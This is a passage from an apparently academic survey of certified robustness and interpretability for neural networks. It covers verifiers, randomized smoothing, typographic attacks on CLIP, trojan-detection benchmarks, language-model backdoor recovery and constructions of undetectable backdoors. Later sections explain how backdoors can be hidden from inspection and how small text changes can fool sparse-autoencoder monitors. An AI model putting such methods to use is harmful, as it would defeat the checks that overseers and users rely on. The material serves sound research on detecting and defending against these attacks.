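| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, ε = 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

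Verifiers have become much faster on ACAS Xu, where some problems once took days and the time limit is now 116 seconds. But the overall 94% isn't the chance of certifying a typical picture, because nearly a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and the CIFAR-100 set leaves out pictures that a simple verifier could already certify. The perfect result on VGG-16 is also limited, because some of those 18 problems let the attacker change only one pixel. Even VGG-16 has less than a fiftieth as many weights as the language model Llama 3 8B.

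### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network's units altogether. They turn any classifier into a new one that decides by vote:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add independent random noise to every value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify each copy with the original network.
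3. Answer with the most common class.

If the network gives the winning class to a noisy copy with probability at least p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

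The proof considers the worst network that is consistent with p. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The most damage occurs if the network's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to that movement. The winning class then keeps a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.25 can reduce the probability from 90% to 61%, and one of length 0.32 can reduce it to 50%, where the vote can change. Cohen and colleagues proved that p alone isn't enough to guarantee a larger radius.

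Random sampling can certify a vote over a network's answers on randomly altered copies of a picture, because a small shift of the picture can change the vote only slightly. It can't certify an ordinary network, so the certificate applies to the vote and not to the original network's answer on a single picture.

The usual 8/255 budget allows changes to a CIFAR-10 picture with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, and a radius of 0.32 is less than a fifth of that. A change of length 0.32, spread evenly over the picture, alters each value by only about 1.5 steps out of 255. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 1.74 would require the network to misclassify no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify.

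Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics card. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the certified radius can't exceed roughly 4σ, or about 1 with σ = 0.25. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture with 100 copies.

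*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that makes certification nearly ten times as fast by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation. The calculation treats the network as linear near the picture, so the guarantee seems to depend on the accuracy of that approximation.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

A developer can also build a network whose scores can't change quickly. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change to the input. If the winning class leads the next one by a margin m, the answer is safe within an ℓ2 radius of

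m / (√2·L),

as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain. The √2 allows for a perturbation that lowers the winning score and raises its rival at the same time. With L = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.35. The certificate takes one forward pass and involves no sampling.

A useful value of L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid limit, but ten layers that can each double a change give a limit of 1,024, which leaves almost no certified radius. Developers therefore use layers that can't magnify a change. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a network, scaled to two billion weights, built from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length, and from steps that shift parts of the picture sideways. The design leaves out attention, the operation at the centre of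 most language models, because there is no comparably simple limit on its sensitivity.

### How many answers can be certified?

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at the stated budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and no future attack can reduce it if the proof and its assumptions hold. The table includes the 2019 smoothing results for comparison. Ladner and colleagues describe the networks in the first three rows as state of the art.

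| Method | Test and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| α,β-CROWN, Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| α,β-CROWN, Ladner and colleagues | TinyImageNet, ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
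| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ2, 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | 57% | 37% |

The ℓ2 budgets look similar to the ℓ∞ ones but allow the attacker much less change. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change 1,296 values by one step each, which is less than 1% of the values in a typical ImageNet picture. At a radius of 1, smoothing certified more ImageNet pictures in 2019 than LipNeXt did in 2026, although smoothing's certificates have a small chance of being wrong and take far more computation.

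At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 35.49%, less than half the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained network keeps under attack. Slow verification explains little of this gap, because the verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of the pictures. The certified network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 36.83%. Its developers trained it to keep the bounds tight, and this kind of training lowers accuracy.

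Computing time can be a serious obstacle to verification at smaller perturbation budgets. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, the verifier α,β-CROWN could not decide 14.33% of the pictures for a wider network at 2/255. Across six networks and 60,000 tasks, it ran out of time on 2,994, and running those attempts one after another would take about 35 days.

### What a certificate leaves open

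A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently calls a cat a dog can be certified to call every nearby picture a dog too. Brau and colleagues reply that no current method can check correctness on a new input, because that would require knowing the right label. On test data, where the labels are known, certified accuracy counts only answers that are both correct and certified.

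A certificate for one photograph at 8/255 doesn't cover other photographs, or the same one at 9/255. Verification can sometimes cover a whole region of inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so Katz and colleagues could state and prove rules for every situation within given ranges. This works well for small control systems, but it doesn't carry over easily to photographs, because nobody can write down the limits of "every picture of a stop sign".

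Turning a picture by a few degrees can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Verifiers can handle some such changes if someone describes them mathematically. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, verifiers had to determine whether an indoor object classifier would keep its answer when a camera moved. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, 93 of them by proving that the answer would stay the same, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another set used a generative network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. The verifier proved 64 of those 72 cases and found counterexamples for the other eight. Such a proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include what a camera will record.

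Researchers have also adapted smoothing to patches and image transformations, and *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites several of these methods. Each method still works only for changes described in advance. An unfamiliar street scene has no such description, so certification has the same limit as adversarial training.

Before deployment, a developer can certify a network's answers only for pictures that are already available, such as a test set. Certified accuracy on that set estimates how many future answers will have certificates, provided that future pictures resemble the test pictures. A network with a known Lipschitz constant reduces this problem because it can compute a certificate for each new picture as it arrives. The certificate is useful even if an attacker has already altered the picture. If the certified radius around the altered version is at least as large as the largest change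 the attacker could make, the network must give the original the same answer. If the radius is smaller, the system can ask a person or take a cautious action. An attacker could make pictures that always trigger this fallback, so it has to be safe and practical to use often.

Many proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so adding 1 to this number and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so the network's answer for an input close to the decision boundary can change from one machine to another.

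Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point rounding errors. They found inputs that violated an exact verifier's guarantees for trained networks. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed networks whose actual robustness was very different from what an exact verifier calculated. They also used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from the verifier.

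The competition has also had to deal with rounding. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one verifier's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every input to stay exactly within the limits and checked the outputs with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

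Verifiers can allow for rounding by widening their bounds to include the largest possible error. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say it does this on ordinary processors, but don't say the same of its faster calculations on graphics processors. Whoever deploys a network still has to make sure the proof matches the deployed system's arithmetic.

Verifiers can also contain programming errors. The organisers penalised 94 of NeuralSAT's answers and one of α,β-CROWN's for being wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. One set of test problems contains hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. In the longer term, the organisers want every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier.

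## Can looking inside a network reveal its weaknesses in advance?

Attacks test only some of the inputs a network could receive, and certificates cover only the changes that someone has described. A developer might hope to predict the remaining failures through interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes.

### The argument from lack of understanding

The worry about deploying networks that nobody understands rests on three premises:

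1. A network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all.
2. A claim about the untested inputs therefore needs either a mathematical proof or an understanding of what the network computes.
3. For large deployed networks, both the proofs and the understanding are incomplete.

If all three are true, nobody can rule out exploitable quirks in such a network before deploying it.

The first premise is hardly in dispute, since even a tiny picture has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions within the usual limit on the size of the change. The second is more open to challenge, because engineers and doctors rely on many things they don't fully understand. Regulators, for example, approve medicines based on trials even when nobody knows exactly how the medicines work. This comparison supports trusting a network's measured accuracy on unaltered inputs, but not its robustness. A trial predicts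 how later patients will do because nobody selects those patients to make the medicine fail, whereas an attacker does select inputs to make the network fail.

Ciphers are a better comparison because they do face opponents. Nobody has proved the common ones secure, and people trust them mainly because many skilled attackers have failed to break them. A defence for neural networks could earn trust in the same way, but so far experts who designed an attack for a particular defence have usually broken it.

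Understanding a model doesn't make it safe. Small changes fool even the linear cat-or-dog model, which is completely transparent. This is consistent with the second premise, which requires only that understanding a model should reveal its weakness, because anyone can use the linear model's weights to work out the most harmful change to an input. Having all the weights of a deep network isn't enough, since no known method can always calculate the worst case from them quickly.

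Understanding the network is also not always necessary. Randomized smoothing certifies the network's majority vote over noisy copies of an input without any knowledge of what its units do. The second premise allows for this, since a proof can satisfy it in place of understanding.

The third premise therefore matters most. Proofs of robustness are clearly incomplete, because at the usual perturbation budget they cover fewer than half of a network's answers even on CIFAR-10. How well researchers understand networks depends on what they can find by looking inside them.

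### Attacks that inspection predicted

In 2021 Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, which many attackers use as a surrogate, and found units that respond both to an object and to its written name. This suggested that the written name might affect the model much as the object would, and paper labels with the wrong word did cause errors. *Dyslexify* (2025) credits Goh and colleagues with these "typographic attacks" and lists later uses, such as bypassing safety filters and diverting vision-language models from their task.

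Knowing the cause of a weakness can also suggest a way to fix it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a method that finds the parts of CLIP that process written text and suppresses them while the model is in use.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used a network's activations to find ordinary pictures that mislead it. Their method has four steps:

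1. Adjust the internal settings of an image generator until it produces patches that make the network choose a particular wrong class.
2. Run these patches and a collection of natural pictures through the network, and record the activations.
3. Select the natural pictures whose activations are most like those of the generated patches.
4. Paste each one into other photographs, and keep those that fool the network most effectively.

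The method automatically reproduced some attacks that people had found by hand. Its results are easier to interpret than a pattern of coloured noise, because a person can name the object in the pasted picture.

Much of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into a few learned directions. Researchers hope each direction stands for one feature, which they can identify from the pictures that activate it most.

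Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 directions on CLIP models, allowing only 64 to be active for each picture. To estimate how much direction j contributes to the match between a picture and a text, they computed

Rⱼ ≈ aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the activation of the direction and y is the match score. They first measured how much each direction usually contributes on correct pictures of a class. They then looked for pictures of other things that matched the class name strongly, and flagged any direction whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual value.

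They inspected the flagged directions by hand and reported more than 220 failure cases. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others from compound names, such as "Egyptian cat". The rest involved text in the image or misleading visual cues.

They also examined a skin cancer classifier built on a medical version of CLIP. A red tint activated one of the directions the classifier relied on most, and the classifier treated the tint as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers added red to the test pictures, the share of melanomas the classifier recognised fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. They then retrained it while randomly varying the signal along that direction, to make the signal less useful as evidence. After retraining, adding red reduced the share by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

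An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the cause of these errors. But the method covers only the last layer, and most of the directions it found had no clear meaning. The weaknesses it does find involve changes that are visible and easy to name, such as a written word, a red tint or a pasted object, whereas the faint patterns that PGD computes usually are not. Researchers studying superposition have predicted such patterns from the overlap between features, but most successfully in small or heavily compressed networks.

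### How many planted flaws do the tools find?

Successful examples don't show how many weaknesses the tools miss. To measure this, researchers plant backdoors, also called trojans, and check whether people can identify the triggers using the tools. Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four had a small patch as a trigger, four a visual style such as wood grain, and four a natural object. For example, the network learned to label many pictures containing a fork as "cicada", a kind of insect.

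The researchers first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the network's answer. Even on pictures that already contained a trigger patch, most struggled to do better than a program that simply marks edges.

The researchers then tested nine tools that generate pictures of possible triggers without needing an example. For each tool, 100 people saw its pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time. Showing people the pictures from all nine tools did not significantly improve on this. The most successful tools came from research on adversarial attacks, so the methods for inspecting a network overlap with those for attacking it.

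*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a competition produced a higher score. Entrants also had to find four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and two of the five entries named all four. Both compared the network with a clean one and looked for differences. That works well for planted flaws, but a natural weakness would probably be present in both networks and so wouldn't stand out.

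The results also varied greatly by trigger. The table shows how often people recognised the original 12 triggers with the help of FEUD, the entry with the second-highest average (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*).

| Kind of trigger | Share of people who recognised each trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Natural object | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, doughnut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
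| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Style | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

On styles, the average is no better than guessing. FEUD's designers aimed it mainly at patches, but the other entries also did poorly on styles.

Recovering planted triggers from language models has proved even harder. In a 2023 competition, entrants received models with backdoors and the harmful outputs those backdoors produced, and had to reconstruct the triggers. Recall measured how closely their answers matched the planted text. The best methods scored about 0.16, according to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024). *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that randomly chosen sentences scored 0.14, because short phrases sometimes match by chance.

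But finding *some* text that produced the harmful output was easy, with success rates close to 100%. The models therefore had many triggers that nobody had planted, so a developer who finds and blocks one can't conclude that the planted trigger is gone.

Reese and colleagues describe a much larger effort, the TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its teams developed two main ways to detect backdoors. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and worked best on small models. The other searches for an input that acts as a trigger, which takes more computation but works better on larger models. Clean networks also had "natural trojans", accidental weaknesses that both methods could mistake for planted ones.

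The detectors' accuracy also depended on how strongly a model had learned its backdoor. In one of the programme's tests, four detectors separated backdoored language models from clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then tested detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and at worst, a detector did about as well as guessing.

These benchmarks are probably easier than the task in practice. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, which should make them easier to find than natural flaws. However, a tool that fails to identify wood grain as a trigger may still be useful for other work.

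### Misleading the inspection

A company could also monitor a model's internal activations during use and flag suspicious ones. In the TrojAI programme, researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise from a language model's activations when a backdoor was active. The median score of the best probe for each backdoor was 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the researchers had trained the probes on examples of the trigger, which an inspector looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

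Sparse autoencoders don't need such examples, but an attacker may be able to mislead them. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for small changes to a text that would alter which features the autoencoder reports. In most cases they tested, tiny changes were enough and barely affected the language model's own activations. An attacker might therefore make a harmful request look harmless to a monitor that relies on these features, while the model still processes the request in much the same way. The researchers conclude that the features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing.

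### A backdoor that no efficient inspection can find

Better tools might overcome some of these problems. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some networks, no efficient tool can detect a well-designed backdoor, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe.

One construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" lets a dishonest trainer add a backdoor to any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The trainer adds a check that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the signature is valid, the check changes the classifier's answer. Someone who can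 only send inputs and read the answers can't distinguish this model from the original, but someone who reads the weights might notice the check, which the construction doesn't try to hide.

Their stronger result also covers inspectors who can read the weights. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces networks with one hidden layer and the score

s(x) = Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

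The sign of the score determines which of two classes the network chooses. An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a normal distribution and each bᵢ evenly from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer first chooses a secret key k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign:

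cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + k) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

All the terms change sign together, so the score also changes sign and the network chooses the other class. For inputs with d values, the key can be small enough to change only about dᶜ of them and have an ℓ2 length of about dᶜ, where c can be any fixed number above zero.

To anyone without the key, the gᵢ look like ordinary random draws. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient inspector can detect the backdoor under these conditions:

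- The network is of the kind just described. A similar result holds for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, but it relies on a different assumption, the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.
- The trainer secretly controls the random numbers. The rest of the training can follow the agreed procedure exactly, on the agreed data.
- Certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions, called lattice problems, are hard in the worst case. Cryptographers base newer encryption methods on the same kind of problem.
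- The inspector's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The inspector may see all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

The theorem poses a problem for certification. Even if someone invented a training method that left no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer who could plant such a backdoor could deliver a network that has an adversarial example close to every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust network.

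The theorem concerns deliberately planted weaknesses and doesn't show that natural ones are undetectable. An honest trainer has no reason to hide a key in the random numbers, and anyone who can compute a gradient can find natural adversarial examples. The theorem may apply to a company that downloads a network from a stranger, but it doesn't apply to developers who train their own networks unless an insider or a supplier has tampered with the random numbers.

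### Later replies

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Goldwasser and colleagues didn't analyse what an attacker could do without the key in the lattice-based construction. Such an attacker can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no special advantage because the network was already so fragile.

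Bogdanov and colleagues then constructed a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage, in networks with many layers. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has little chance of distinguishing the backdoored network from an honest one. However, the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is the opposite of what an ordinary adversarial example does.

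*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to image classifiers in practical use, including ResNet-18 and vision transformers. The backdoors succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, and three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. The proof of undetectability assumes that sparse PCA is hard, and it covers only comparisons between the backdoored network and a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. An inspector with a trusted copy of the original could therefore still notice that someone had changed the weights.

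An attacker who can only corrupt the training data has less power to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who use the labels of training examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. If the model can learn this rule through training, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In tests on four language models, hiding and recovering such rules succeeded or failed together. But the result assumes that the defender has examples of triggers, and it applies to working out the rule rather than detecting that a model has a backdoor.

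A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that this is possible for some tasks. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input with no constant term, so that

f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u) for any u.

To check a suspicious input x without running the model on it directly, the defender chooses a random u, runs the model on x + u and on u, and subtracts the second output from the first. If x + u and u each look like ordinary random inputs, each is unlikely to activate the backdoor. Repeating this with different values of u and combining the results further reduces the chance of an error.

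The method works only for tasks with a known mathematical structure, such as computing a function that is nearly linear or polynomial. Nobody has shown that recognising a cat in a photograph has such a structure. Randomized smoothing doesn't need it, but a dishonest trainer can make the network wrong throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so the network will misclassify most of the noisy copies and the majority answer will be wrong. For networks from outside suppliers, Reese and colleagues therefore recommend checking where a model and its data came from, having a dedicated team attack it before deployment, and monitoring it in use. They warn that even after a defender finds a backdoor and tries to remove it, nobody can yet be certain it is gone.
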